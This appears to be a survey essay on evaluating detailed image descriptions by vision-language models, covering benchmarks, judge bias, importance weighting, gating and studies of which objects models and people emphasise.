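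VELA sometimes misses important objects that occupy little of the image. In one example, a small white building stands at the centre of a scene with little else of interest. The reference describes the building closely, but the model's text describes it only as "a grand white building". On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the text's descriptiveness at 0.62, while VELA gave it 0.89 and GPT-4o 0.9. Matsuda and colleagues suspect that VELA's image-processing component failed to recognise the building as a key object. The low human rating may mean that some raters care about importance even when the instructions mention only quantity, although one case can't establish that.

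### When a model replaces the human judge

The judges that agreed best with people on CapArena were vision-language models, but such judges may not be impartial. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 images and then score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores.

A model that gives itself high scores may just write good captions or score all captions generously. To allow for this, Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They standardised each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, to remove differences in generosity. They then standardised each row in the same way to remove differences in caption quality. The resulting number where a model's row and column meet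 shows how much more it favours its own captions than the other judges do.

That number was positive for all 12 models, whether or not the judges had references. If each sign were a coin toss, all 12 would be positive once in 4,096 tries. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02 with references, close to the maximum of 3.32 possible with 12 judges. GPT-4o had one of the lowest, 0.55 with references and 1.08 without. Because these values are standardised, they show which judges stand out but not how many points a model gains by judging itself.

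Models can also give higher scores to captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5 gave relatively high scores to its successors, and models built on Qwen tended to score one another's captions highly. Combining the scores of five judges reduced the self-preference measure to 0.15, and the combined scores agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's alone.

The captions in this experiment were one sentence long, and the judges graded each as a whole. The bias may be smaller in checklist benchmarks, because deciding whether a text mentions a red car leaves less room for preference, but Koyama and colleagues didn't test that. The result is still a reason for caution about DeCapBench, where GPT-4o judges its own descriptions as well as other models'.

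A judge trained on another model's labels can also learn that model's preferences, so its agreement with those labels can overstate its agreement with people. In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on FRABench, a dataset of 325,000 labels, mostly assigned by GPT-4o, that cover 112 aspects of quality. On image-understanding tasks outside its training data, such as medical questions, the judge matched 90.4% of GPT-4o's labels but only 80.9% of the labels that people gave to a subset.

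### What did the raters count as complete?

| Collection | Raters | What a complete description includes | Accuracy rated separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapArena | Graduate students in language processing | Salient objects and important details, as each rater sees them | No |
| DOCENT | Art history students | Every detail in the expert's description | Yes |
| LongCap-Arena | Online workers | All observed objects and relationships | Yes |

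Raters following these instructions could reach different verdicts on the street photograph. A LongCap-Arena rater should find description B more descriptive than A, because B reports more of what is visible. A DOCENT rater's verdict depends on the reference, because B omits less of the original ten-fact list, but A omits less of the second annotator's list, which is mostly about the accident. A CapArena rater can decide that the accident matters most and choose A.

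A metric that counts every item equally would agree with the LongCap-Arena rater and disagree with the CapArena rater. High agreement with ratings of descriptiveness, or with DOCENT's judgments of omissions, shows that a metric counts details much as people do when instructed to count them. CapArena is the only one of the three collections whose raters were explicitly asked to judge importance, but their votes also reflect everything else they noticed.

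### Why a high correlation doesn't show that a metric registers importance

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of descriptions and always prefer the one that reports the main subject better. In 80 pairs, that description also covers more items. In the other 20, the rejected description covers more items but neglects the main subject. A metric that only counts items would therefore match people's choices 80% of the time, slightly above the 78.2% agreement among CapArena's annotators, even though it gives every item equal weight.

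The conflicting pairs may be even rarer in practice. Cheng and colleagues found that most descriptions cover the main content, so there are few pairs in which only one description covers it. Model rankings are no more informative, because a stronger model's descriptions are likely to be more accurate, cover more and include better-chosen details. A metric that measures any one of these qualities will rank the models roughly as people do.

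Individual votes can be just as ambiguous. In one CapArena pair, GPT-4o-mini's description includes a long scrape along the side of a car, while InternVL2-26B's describes the car as having no apparent damage. The raters preferred the first description, but it is unclear from the vote whether they were rewarding it for including the scrape, which may well be the most important detail in the photograph, or penalizing the second description for being false.

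### A test with equal recall

To isolate importance, researchers would have to hold everything else constant. They could write pairs of true descriptions with the same item recall, about the same length and equally good prose, so that only the choice of missing items differs. For the street photograph, description A could face this shortened version of B:

"The sky is overcast, the asphalt is wet, and the traffic light is red. There is a striped awning and a sign that reads BAKERY."

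Both texts state five of the ten facts and have an item recall of 0.5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Their lengths differ by one word. If people who need a replacement for the photograph consistently chose A, a metric that counts all facts equally could not reproduce their choice, because it gives both texts the same score, but a metric that gives more weight to the accident could. Over many such pairs, the share of human choices that a metric reproduces would measure how well it accounts for importance, and a share near 50% would mean that the metric doesn't account for it.

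None of the three collections includes this test. The models or people who wrote their descriptions did so without controls, so recall, accuracy and length all vary at once. Researchers could approximate the test with DOCENT. For 75 of its artworks, students marked the omissions in each description and compared every pair, which gives 450 pairs with both kinds of judgment. Researchers could select the pairs in which the descriptions omit about the same amount of the reference and contain similar numbers of mistakes, then check whether the students' overall preference depends on which passages are missing.

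## Can a score weigh important details above trivial ones?

When every fact counts equally, description B of the street beats description A, although B leaves out the accident. A benchmark can reverse that order only by treating some facts as more important than others. One way is to give each fact an *importance weight*, a number that makes it count for more or less in the score. If fact $i$ has the weight $w_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when a description states the fact correctly and 0 otherwise, the weighted score is

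$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If all the weights are equal, this score is item recall. A *gate* is stricter, because it sets the whole score to zero if any essential fact is missing or wrong.

To weigh details by importance, someone has to decide which facts matter. They can base that decision on the type of fact, the area an object covers, the number of people who mention it, or a language model's rating.

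### Weighting the ten facts

Suppose a benchmark gives a weight of 3 to each of facts 1 to 3 (the cyclist, the dented car and the kneeling woman) and a weight of 1 to each of the other seven. The weights add up to 16. Descriptions A and C state the three heavy facts and two light ones, so they score 11/16, or 0.69. B states seven light facts and scores 7/16, or 0.44. If each of the three heavy facts has weight $w$ instead, A earns $3w+2$ points against B's 7, so A leads whenever $w$ is greater than 5/3.

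I chose these weights by knowing what the photograph is about. A benchmark with thousands of images needs a rule that sets them.

Weights by type are the easiest to apply because a parser already labels each element by type. CompreCap's weights rank A above B and CAPTURE's rank B above A, but neither set depends on what the photograph shows. The weights in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* would count the red of the traffic light twice as much as the presence of the cyclist.

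Weighting by area, as CompreCap's S-Cov measure does, favours large things. Suppose the sky fills 40% of the street photograph, the wet road 25%, the parked cars 9%, the tree 8%, the dented car 6%, the cyclist 4%, the woman and the awning 3% each, and the sign and the traffic light 1% each. A then covers 39% of the picture and B covers 87%. Area shows whether a description accounts for the whole image, but it is a poor guide to what the image is about, because a photograph of an accident usually includes a lot of road and sky.

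Consensus weights depend on how many people mention a fact. CIDEr weights runs of words this way, and the Pyramid method, which is used to evaluate summaries, weights each fact by the number of reference summaries that contain it. For the street photograph, five facts appear in both annotators' lists and get a weight of 2 each, while ten appear in only one list and get a weight of 1 each, for a total of 20. A states all five shared facts and scores 10/20. B states two shared facts and five others, and scores 9/20. If all fifteen facts had equal weight, B would lead by 7/15 to 5/15.

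Weighting details by consensus therefore removes B's lead without anyone having to judge importance directly. With only two annotators the weights are coarse, because both mention the wet asphalt and it gets the same weight as the cyclist. With more annotators, the cyclist would get more weight if some of them skipped the asphalt, but most collections have one reference per image.

With a gate on facts 1 to 3, B scores 0. A and C pass, and each scores 2/7, or 0.29, if the remaining seven facts determine the rest of the score.

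| Scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact equal | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| By type, with CompreCap's weights | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| By area | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| By consensus of two annotators | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Facts 1 to 3 weigh 3 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Gate on facts 1 to 3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

A and C tie in every row, because weights and gates affect only how much each fact counts, not where a description puts it.

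### PerceptionRubrics: no credit without the essentials

In *PerceptionRubrics*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around a gate. They argue that averaging dilutes serious errors. One invented digit in a financial table is a failure for someone relying on it, but barely lowers an average over many details.

The benchmark has 1,038 images, selected with a model's help for their density of detail. They cover seven domains, including natural scenes, documents, charts, artworks and software screenshots. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8) described each image independently, then compared, ranked and rewrote the descriptions for up to two rounds. Wei and colleagues discarded images the three models could not agree on, and people checked the remaining reference descriptions, which average 770 words.

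Gemini 3 Pro turned these references into 10,718 yes-or-no criteria, with some refinement by people. Of these, 4,053 cover essential facts, about 3.9 per image, and the other 6,665 cover details that models tend to get wrong, about 6.4 per image. Gemini found these details by comparing the references with other models' descriptions and looking for common or severe errors. For one photograph of a vegetable display, the essential facts are that it shows vegetables, that they are on shelves or tiers, and that they include recognisable kinds such as carrots or cabbage. To meet the finer criteria, the description must state that there are four shelves and that the vegetable in the bottom-left corner is broccoli, and it must not mention people.

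A language judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the description and decides whether it meets each criterion. Let $r_1,\dots,r_j$ be its verdicts on the essential facts and $e_1,\dots,e_k$ its verdicts on the finer criteria, each 1 or 0. Then

$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{j} r_i, \qquad S = G \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i.$$

If any $r_i$ is 0, the product $G$ is 0 and so is the description's score. If all are 1, the score is the share of finer criteria that the description meets. The essential facts earn no points of their own, so a description of the street that stated only facts 1 to 3 would pass the gate and still score 0/7, the same as description B, which misses the accident entirely.

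Wei and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

| Model | Essential facts met | Images with all essential facts met | Finer criteria met, image average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 95.6 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.5 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7 | 84.5 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.6 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
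| GPT-5.4 | 93.6 | 79.6 | 74.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 78.2 | 69.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 51.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 88.5 | 66.8 | 65.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.3 | 35.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 8.4 |

The gate widens the differences between models' scores. If all criteria counted equally, Seed 2.0 Lite would score about 89% and GPT-4o about 49%. Under the gate, they score 70.07% and 12.59%. Every model in the table gets individual essential facts right far more often than it passes the gate. Wei and colleagues call this difference a "Reliability Gap" and take it as evidence that models recognise fragments without perceiving the scene consistently.

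Most of the gap between accuracy on single facts and accuracy on whole images arises because a model must get about four essential facts right at once, so the gap isn't separate evidence of incoherent perception. With 3.9 essential facts per image, a model that gets each one right 95.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get them all right in about 84% of images. Seed 2.0 Lite does so in 83%. The same calculation for GPT-4o predicts 25%, but it scores 32%, which means its errors cluster in certain images more than independent errors would.

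A gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of correctly stated essential facts, it would fail about 18% of the descriptions that should pass. Wei and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge three of the models. It ranked them in the same order as GPT-OSS-120B, which gave scores about 6% lower.

### Do people agree with the gate?

Wei and colleagues compared PerceptionRubrics with human judgment using Vision Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences among their responses in conversations about images. Both ranked the five models compared in the same order (a Spearman correlation of 1.000), and their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.916. DOCCI and DetailCaps matched the human votes much less closely.

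Five models are very few, although two unrelated rankings of five would match exactly only once in 120 tries on average. The comparison is also weak evidence for the gate. The five models are GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6, MiMo-V2.5, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-4o, and the share of finer criteria met, with no gate, puts them in the same order. The rank correlation would therefore still be perfect if Wei and colleagues removed the gate. Better references, harder images or image-specific criteria could explain the benchmark's advantage over DOCCI and DetailCaps. People who vote in Vision Arena may also prefer a response for its reasoning or helpfulness, which a description task doesn't test.

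Across models, the gate and the finer criteria measure nearly the same thing. For six representative models, the share of gates passed predicts the share of finer criteria met almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.98$). The gate still changes some models' rankings. GPT-5.5 ranks 15th of 25 on the finer criteria but 11th on the final score, because it gets the essentials right as often as some models that report more detail. But a gate matters most when someone has to choose between two descriptions of the same image, such as A and B, and comparing model rankings can't show whether people would choose the one that scores higher.

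A more basic objection is that Gemini 3 Pro decided which facts are essential. For natural scenes, it was instructed to list three to five clearly visible elements that are "critical to the image's core meaning". It also had to replace breeds and brands with broader words, such as "dog" for a golden retriever, and leave out colours, materials and states unless they were needed to tell similar objects apart. This avoids penalising short but correct descriptions. But the dent in the car in the street photograph is a state, so it could be left out even though it is part of what makes the scene an accident. The cyclist lying on the road would probably still count as essential, because the instructions preserve actions and interactions.

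People refined the criteria, but Wei and colleagues don't report how often these reviewers changed Gemini's choice of essential facts, or whether people working independently would have chosen the same ones. Under a gate, a description could score 0 or 80 depending on whether one disputed fact is counted as essential.

The choice of models to write the references may also affect the ranking. The top four places go to models from the Seed and Gemini families, both of which helped write the references. Wei and colleagues dropped images on which the three reference-writing models disagreed, which may have removed some that these families find difficult. They report that the best open model trails the leader by more than eight points, and part of that gap could come from how they built the benchmark. Helping to write the references doesn't guarantee a high rank, though. GPT-5.2 was also one of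 the three models, but GPT-5.4 comes ninth.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the score favours long descriptions. Across images, length had no significant correlation with the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions (−0.08) and a weak positive one for Kimi-K2.6's (0.17). However, complicated images probably get longer descriptions and are harder to describe correctly, which could hide a benefit from length on any single image.

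### Severity weights in training

A training reward has to score every description, but a gate gives the same zero to descriptions that nearly pass and those that fail badly. Researchers who train models with image-specific criteria have weighted the criteria instead.

In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) (a different team from CapProbe's) start with five vision-language models that each describe an image. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares these descriptions with one by the model in training. It accepts an element as accurate only if at least three of the five mention it, and looks for accepted elements that the trained model missed or got wrong. It sorts these failures into three levels:

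- critical failures, such as misidentifying the main subject or inventing something;
- important gaps, such as a missing secondary object or a wrong position;
- minor issues, such as unclear phrasing or a lack of fine detail.

Each failure becomes a yes-or-no criterion. Critical criteria have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and minor ones 1, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a new description meets. Gemini classifies how serious each failure is, but the researchers chose the three weights, which they treat as adjustable settings rather than measurements of importance.

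The criteria cover only the trained model's failures, so what the model is rewarded for depends on what it has just written. If it wrote description B of the street, the missing cyclist, car and woman would probably become critical criteria. If it wrote description A, the criteria would cover only the sign, the awning, the parked cars, the tree and the sky, assuming that enough of the five models mentioned them. Under those criteria, description B would earn the full reward without mentioning the accident. A model that already reports accidents may well continue to do so, but not because of this reward.

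Huang and colleagues tested the weights by training a model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's descriptions of 500 test images with those of the untrained version. The trained model won 66.4% of the comparisons with severity weights and 64.0% with equal weights, a difference of 12 images. In their other tests, the same configuration with severity weights won 67.6%, 68.6% and 69.0%, so training runs with identical settings differed by as much as the weights seemed to add. The result with equal weights is lower than all four results with severity weights, which is some evidence that severity weights help, but there was only one run with equal weights.

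Having criteria for each image made a much larger difference. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with four general criteria, including clarity and conciseness, the win rate fell from 67.6% to 55.6%. In 61% of direct comparisons, annotators chose the 7-billion-parameter version over the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but this result reflects the whole method, so it can't show what the weights contributed.

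A different group later built on RubiCap. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (Ji, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write descriptions, write criteria and judge whether the descriptions meet them. Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on examples of all three tasks generated by GPT-5.5. During reinforcement learning, it writes sixteen descriptions of an image. A second copy of the model uses four of them, the image and two reference descriptions to write criteria that apply to all sixteen.

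This copy also sets the weights. Its instructions assign 3 to "a central fact or severe factual error", 2 to an important difference in quality and 1 to a useful secondary difference. The idea of a central fact therefore comes partly from the instructions and partly from GPT-5.5's examples.

The two copies don't stay the same. Only the one that writes descriptions learns from the rewards. If $\theta$ stands for its parameters and $\phi$ for those of the copy that writes and applies the criteria, each update in the best-performing version sets

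$$\phi \leftarrow 0.99\,\phi + 0.01\,\theta.$$

The second copy slowly follows the first, so the criteria can keep up with the descriptions without changing abruptly. Averaged over two collections, descriptions from this version beat the original model's 72.1% of the time, compared with 66.6% when the second copy stayed fixed. Across five collections, the method won 72.8% of comparisons, compared with 69.9% for Ji and colleagues' reproduction of RubiCap. In their component tests, they varied how the copies start and how they change, but not the weights.

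Ji and colleagues require specific wording, whereas Gemini's instructions for the PerceptionRubrics gate favour broad wording. For Ji and colleagues, if an image clearly shows five masks and the number matters, "multiple masks" must fail. Each approach suits its purpose, because a gate has to be fair to any correct description, while a training reward has to distinguish between sixteen descriptions that may all mention masks.

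That purpose also limits what importance weights can do in training. Both methods reward a description according to how far its score exceeds the group average. If all sixteen descriptions mention the cyclist, the criterion for mentioning him raises every score equally and has no effect on what the model learns, whether its weight is 1 or 3. A heavy weight affects training only when some descriptions include the main subject and others omit it.

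### Important to whom?

Which details matter most in the street photograph depends on where it is used. On a news site, the accident would be the main point, as it has been so far. On a page about the bakery, the sign and the awning might matter more, and a report on road maintenance might use the photograph for its wet asphalt.

*Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a text's purpose determines what it should contain. It distinguishes descriptions, which replace an image for someone who can't see it, from captions, which add information for someone who can. Its example is a photograph in the Wikipedia article on bananas, whose description and caption are both accurate but not interchangeable. The description says that the photograph shows several bunches of bananas in a grocery store, while the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety.

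Concadia collects 96,918 such pairs from Wikipedia, each with a paragraph from the surrounding article. A description and caption of the same image are closer in meaning than a random pair, but they emphasise different things. Descriptions contain more adjectives and common nouns, with frequent phrases such as "white shirt" and "dark hair", while captions contain more proper names, such as "San Francisco". In an experiment with texts by people and by models, Kreiss and colleagues found further evidence that the two serve different purposes. They conclude that a system trained to write captions is inadequate for writing descriptions, and that evaluation must take a text's purpose into account.

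The surrounding text matters even when a description is meant to replace the image. Models generated better descriptions and captions when they were given a representation of the article. Kreiss and colleagues also cite studies by Stangl and colleagues (2020 and 2021), in which blind and low-vision readers valued descriptions that connect an image to its context. This evidence suggests that a description of a photograph of politicians in a news article should cover the visible scene, name the politicians and say what they are doing. The same readers might have little use for the names on another site.

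A name taken from the article that accompanies an image could be the most useful word in a description, yet a judge that sees only the image might reject it as unsupported. A reference written without the article wouldn't contain the name either, so no fixed set of weights could reward it.

Most datasets provide images without their context. Kreiss and colleagues point out that people who described images for MSCOCO or Localized Narratives had to rely on their own assumptions about what was relevant, because they saw no surrounding page. Consensus weights based on such descriptions would reflect what people mention when they haven't been told the description's purpose. That may be a reasonable default, but most readers encounter pictures in a context that affects which details matter.

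### Key points for a given instruction

If importance depends on purpose, a benchmark can specify the purpose before scoring. CaptionQA does this for whole domains by choosing questions according to intended use. *AnyCap Project* (2025) does it for each item in its benchmark, AnyCapEval, which covers images, video and audio. Each item includes a request, such as to describe the position or appearance of a particular person.

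For each instruction $q$ and reference description, the benchmark has a list of key points that covers the information the instruction requires. GPT-4o counts how many of them a description contains. The score, called key-point density, is the number of matched points per hundred words:

$$\text{KPD} = \frac{N_{\text{match}}}{L_{\text{words}}} \times 100.$$

Anything the instruction didn't ask for earns no points and lowers the score by making the text longer. In effect, each requested fact has a weight of 1 and every other fact has a weight of 0.

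The ranking of the three street descriptions can change completely with the instruction. Suppose one instruction is to describe the people and what has happened to them, with facts 1 to 3 as key points, and another is to describe the shop front, with the sign and the awning as key points.

| Instruction | A (28 words) | B (29 words) | C (26 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the people and what has happened to them | 10.7 | 0 | 11.5 |
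| Describe the shop front | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |

Both rows use the same descriptions and facts. Like other density scores, this one favours short texts, which is why C scores higher than A on the first instruction. The project therefore penalises descriptions whose length falls outside an acceptable range.

Models' descriptions often don't focus on what the instruction requests. On the image tasks, GPT-4o's descriptions averaged 2.89 key points per hundred words. The average rose to 4.54 after a second model, trained to revise descriptions to fit the instruction, edited them. Among the content categories, instructions about viewpoint had the largest gain, from 2.94 to 5.00. For instructions about position, the average rose from 1.55 to 3.48. Adding requested facts and cutting unrequested ones both raise density, so the gains may come from either or both.

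AnyCapEval includes only key points relevant to the user's instruction, but it still counts them all equally. If a user asks about the people in the street, the woman's position counts as much as the man's.

### When nobody knows the purpose

Some descriptions have to be written before anyone knows which details will matter. A company that describes millions of images to train a model can't predict what people will ask the model, and a search engine has to index a photograph before anyone searches for it. In these cases, B's inventory of small details becomes an advantage.

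For these uses, there is a good case for counting every fact equally, because any other weights would build in a guess about what people will want, and that guess would be wrong for many of them. But this is a better argument for broad coverage than for any existing list, because equal weighting still favours whatever the list's author split into the most items. The argument also doesn't apply to blind readers on a news site, whose purpose is much easier to predict.

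Benchmarks could publish the judge's verdict on every fact and let users apply their own weights. Someone evaluating descriptions for a news site could give the three facts about the accident a weight of 3, which would put A ahead by 11/16 to 7/16. Someone building a search engine for shops could give that weight to the sign and the awning instead, and B would lead by 11/14 to 5/14.

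## Do descriptions give prominence to what people find important?

Weights and gates can rank description A of the street above B, but they can't distinguish A from C. To do that, a benchmark needs a measure of how important people find each part of the photograph and how prominently each description presents it. Researchers have studied importance since at least 2008. Work on prominence is newer, and most of it concerns short descriptions.

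### Which objects do people name first?

An everyday photograph contains dozens of objects, and people describing it give some priority over others. In *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, Spain and Perona argued that a recognition system should estimate this priority, which they called importance, as well as identify each object. They defined an object's importance as the probability that a person listing the objects in a photograph will name it first.

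Counting only first mentions would waste most of what people write. Spain and Perona therefore modelled each list as a series of balls drawn from an urn, in which important objects tend to come out early. In the simplest model of this kind, object $i$ has importance $\pi_i$, all the importances add up to 1, and the probability that a list begins with objects 1, 2 and 3 in that order is

$$P(1,2,3) = \pi_1 \cdot \frac{\pi_2}{1-\pi_1} \cdot \frac{\pi_3}{1-\pi_1-\pi_2}.$$

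Each factor is an object's share of the importance still left in the urn. If the cyclist has an importance of 0.5 and the dented car 0.3, the chance that someone names the cyclist and then the car is $0.5 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.3$. Fitting the model means finding the importance values that make people's lists most probable. An object that people rarely name first but usually name second can therefore have a fairly high importance.

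According to a summary of this research in *Modeling the Visual and Linguistic Importance of Objects* (2012), an object's position and size predicted its importance, but its low-level saliency (how much it stands out in brightness or colour) did not. *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg and colleagues, 2012) studied which objects people mention at all when they describe a picture. Size and position also mattered in that study, as did the object's category and whether it was unusual for its setting.

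People also give priority to large, central objects, so a model is at fault only if it does this too much.

### What changes when an object disappears?

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) measures an object's importance by removing it from the photograph, a method called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS). If the object matters to the scene, descriptions of the edited photograph should differ a lot from descriptions of the original.

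Wen and colleagues started from photographs used in eye-tracking research. GPT-4o listed the objects in each one, except background such as sky and ground. A segmentation model outlined the objects, and an image generator removed them one at a time and filled the gaps. The researchers excluded objects that covered more than 30% of the picture, since removing them could change the whole scene. Two people checked each altered image. The final set has 307 scenes, each with three to six altered versions, and 1,306 altered versions in all.

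People and 19 models received the same instruction to guess in one sentence what might be happening and to avoid mentioning objects that don't help explain the scene. The 227 participants wrote 16,603 valid descriptions, about ten per image. No participant saw two versions of the same scene. Each model wrote five descriptions per image.

A sentence-embedding model turns each description into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Let $u_j$ stand for the vectors of the descriptions of the original scene, and $v_k$ for those of the version without object $o$. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

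$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{j,\,k}\ \cos(u_j, v_k).$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Suppose the descriptions of the street with and without the cyclist have an average similarity of 0.55, and those with and without the awning have an average similarity of 0.90. The cyclist then scores 0.45 and the awning 0.10. The object with the highest score in a scene is its critical object.

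To measure how much people agree, Wen and colleagues split the participants who described each altered image into two groups of about five. The two groups had the same critical object in 73% of scenes. The models matched the first group in 57% to 65% of scenes, and random picks would match in about 25%. For the full ranking of objects in a scene, Kendall's $\tau$ averaged 0.58 between the two human groups and 0.37 to 0.51 between models and people.

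In one scene, all 19 models missed the object that was critical for people, a fishing rod. Without the rod, people described a pile of rubbish instead of fishing equipment. The models' descriptions depended more on a white bird, which takes up far more of the picture.

### Do models rely too much on size?

Wen and colleagues then correlated the CSS scores of all 1,306 removed objects with four properties: size, closeness to the centre, low-level saliency and whether the object was a person. The models' scores correlated more strongly than people's scores with the first three properties, and less strongly with whether the object was a person.

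People's scores were also related to low-level saliency, unlike in the earlier research. The difference may come from how Wen and colleagues measured saliency. They used the most salient point within each object's outline, and a larger outline contains more points, so their measure partly reflects size.

They call size the main cause of the gap between models and people. Models that relied on size more than people did tended to pick people's critical object less often ($r = -0.61$, $p = 0.02$), while the other three properties showed no significant relation. That is suggestive, but correcting for the four properties tested would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result does not meet. The 19 models also come from only six families.

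If the finding about size holds, it counts against weighting coverage by area. CompreCap's S-Cov measure gives a well-described object credit in proportion to the pixels it covers, so it rewards the reliance on size that Wen and colleagues find excessive. In the street photograph, the parked cars cover 9% of the picture and the cyclist covers 4%, so a model that describes the cars in detail and neglects the cyclist scores higher under S-Cov than one that does the reverse. Wen and colleagues didn't test any coverage metric, so this criticism of S-Cov is an inference. They also never removed background or very large objects, so their results provide no evidence about the sky or the road.

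### How solid is the gap between models and people?

Some of the gap comes from scenes that people disagree about. Wen and colleagues estimated how often descriptions from single participants would give the same critical object as everyone's descriptions combined, and sorted the scenes into four equal groups by this measure.

| How often single participants match the consensus | Models match people (%) | Human groups match each other (%) |
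|---|---|---|
| 23–46% | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| 46–64% | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| 64–85% | 73.5 | 98.7 |
| 85–100% | 91.8 | 100.0 |

About three quarters of the models' mismatches are in the first two rows, where people themselves don't consistently choose the same critical object. People look almost perfectly consistent in the last two rows, partly because the same responses were used to sort the scenes and to measure agreement. Still, the models miss the critical object in about a quarter of the scenes in the third row, where people mostly agree on it.

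The 73% figure may also be too high. The two human groups described the altered images separately, but the published procedure seems to compare both groups with the same ten descriptions of the original scene. Their scores therefore share some data, which a model's scores don't.

The choice of software matters less. Replacing the image generator did not close the gap, and neither did replacing the sentence-embedding model, although fewer models differed significantly from people on low-level saliency under one of the two replacements. Three embedding models ranked the objects almost identically, with correlations of 0.93 or higher, but all three reduce a sentence to a single vector, so they could share weaknesses.

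An embedding also doesn't show why a description changed or stayed the same. Wen and colleagues suggest that models sometimes infer a missing object from its surroundings or describe it as if it were still there. In that case, an object could get a low CSS score even though the model mentions it first.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, studied the same question by covering a third of each image at a time with a black mask, in three positions, and checking which position changed the descriptions most. They tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 images, giving the recent models the same one-sentence prompt. The recent models rarely left out a relevant object that they could recognise. Their main remaining error was that their descriptions sometimes depended on different parts of the image than people's did.

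This error also did the least harm. Descriptions with no identified error had an average similarity of 0.71 to the best human description, compared with 0.56 for those with this error and about 0.4 for those with an invented or unrecognised object. Each image has only three mask positions, so each comparison between a model and people uses just three numbers and is unreliable on its own.

For detailed description, the biggest limitation of both studies is the prompt. It asks for only one sentence, so the results show which objects models and people select when they have little room. A model with 300 words can include both the bird and the fishing rod, so prominence depends on which one it puts first and says more about. The prompt also asks what might be happening, which favours people and actions. Someone asked to describe the same photograph for a blind reader or a shop's website might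 choose differently.

### People who aren't in the picture

Wen and colleagues offered two possible reasons why removing a person from an image changed models' descriptions less than human writers'. Models might mention people less often than human writers do, or they might mention people who aren't there. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias*, tested 22 open models on the same images and found that the second explanation was correct. The models mentioned visible people at least about as often as human writers did. For the 664 images without people, 48.8% of the models' descriptions mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of the human writers' descriptions.

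The effect also appears in the 102 of those images that are most relevant to CSS, where the only person had been removed. Averaged over the 22 models, about 41% of descriptions of these images still mention a person, compared with 15% of human descriptions. A model's description therefore often keeps its main subject even after that person has been removed from the image.

Newer models don't do better. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all mentioned a person in more than half of their descriptions of empty scenes, and three successive generations of GPT models agreed less and less with human writers. The wording of the prompt probably contributes, since asking for a guess about what is happening encourages writers to mention someone doing it, but the human writers had the same prompt.

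The comparison of sensitivity to people has another weakness, which is that Wen and colleagues used about ten human descriptions per image but only five from each model. Averaging more descriptions reduces noise, which usually makes a correlation stronger. Madinei and colleagues found that the correlation between an object being a person and its CSS score was 0.36 for human writers with all their descriptions, but only 0.24 with one description per image. With one description each, seven of the eight models for which they list this figure scored above 0.24. The size of the original gap is therefore uncertain, though these scores don't prove that the models are more sensitive than human writers, because two descriptions by one model vary less than two by different people. The finding about object size is safer in this respect, because extra noise would make the models look less sensitive to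 size, not more.

Madinei and colleagues also examined the grammar of the descriptions, which makes their study one of the few to measure emphasis directly. They took the model descriptions that mention a person where most human writers mention none, and used a parser to find the person's role in the sentence. In 89% of them, the person is the subject of an active clause, as in "someone is preparing". When human descriptions of images without people mention a person, the figure is 58%, and the person has a less prominent role more often than in the model descriptions, as in "a child's room" or "ready for someone". The two groups of sentences aren't perfectly matched, because some of the human writers were describing a hand or a figure that the image's labels had missed.

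In a preference study, people chose between a human-written description and one of the same length by Qwen3-VL-8B. When neither description mentioned a person, they chose the model's 34.5% of the time. When only the model's did, they chose it 16.1% of the time if it stated that someone was present and 32.9% if it only implied someone, for example by saying that a table was ready for guests. An item's role in a sentence can therefore affect how people judge the whole description, but a checklist that covers only whether the text mentions a person would score both versions the same.

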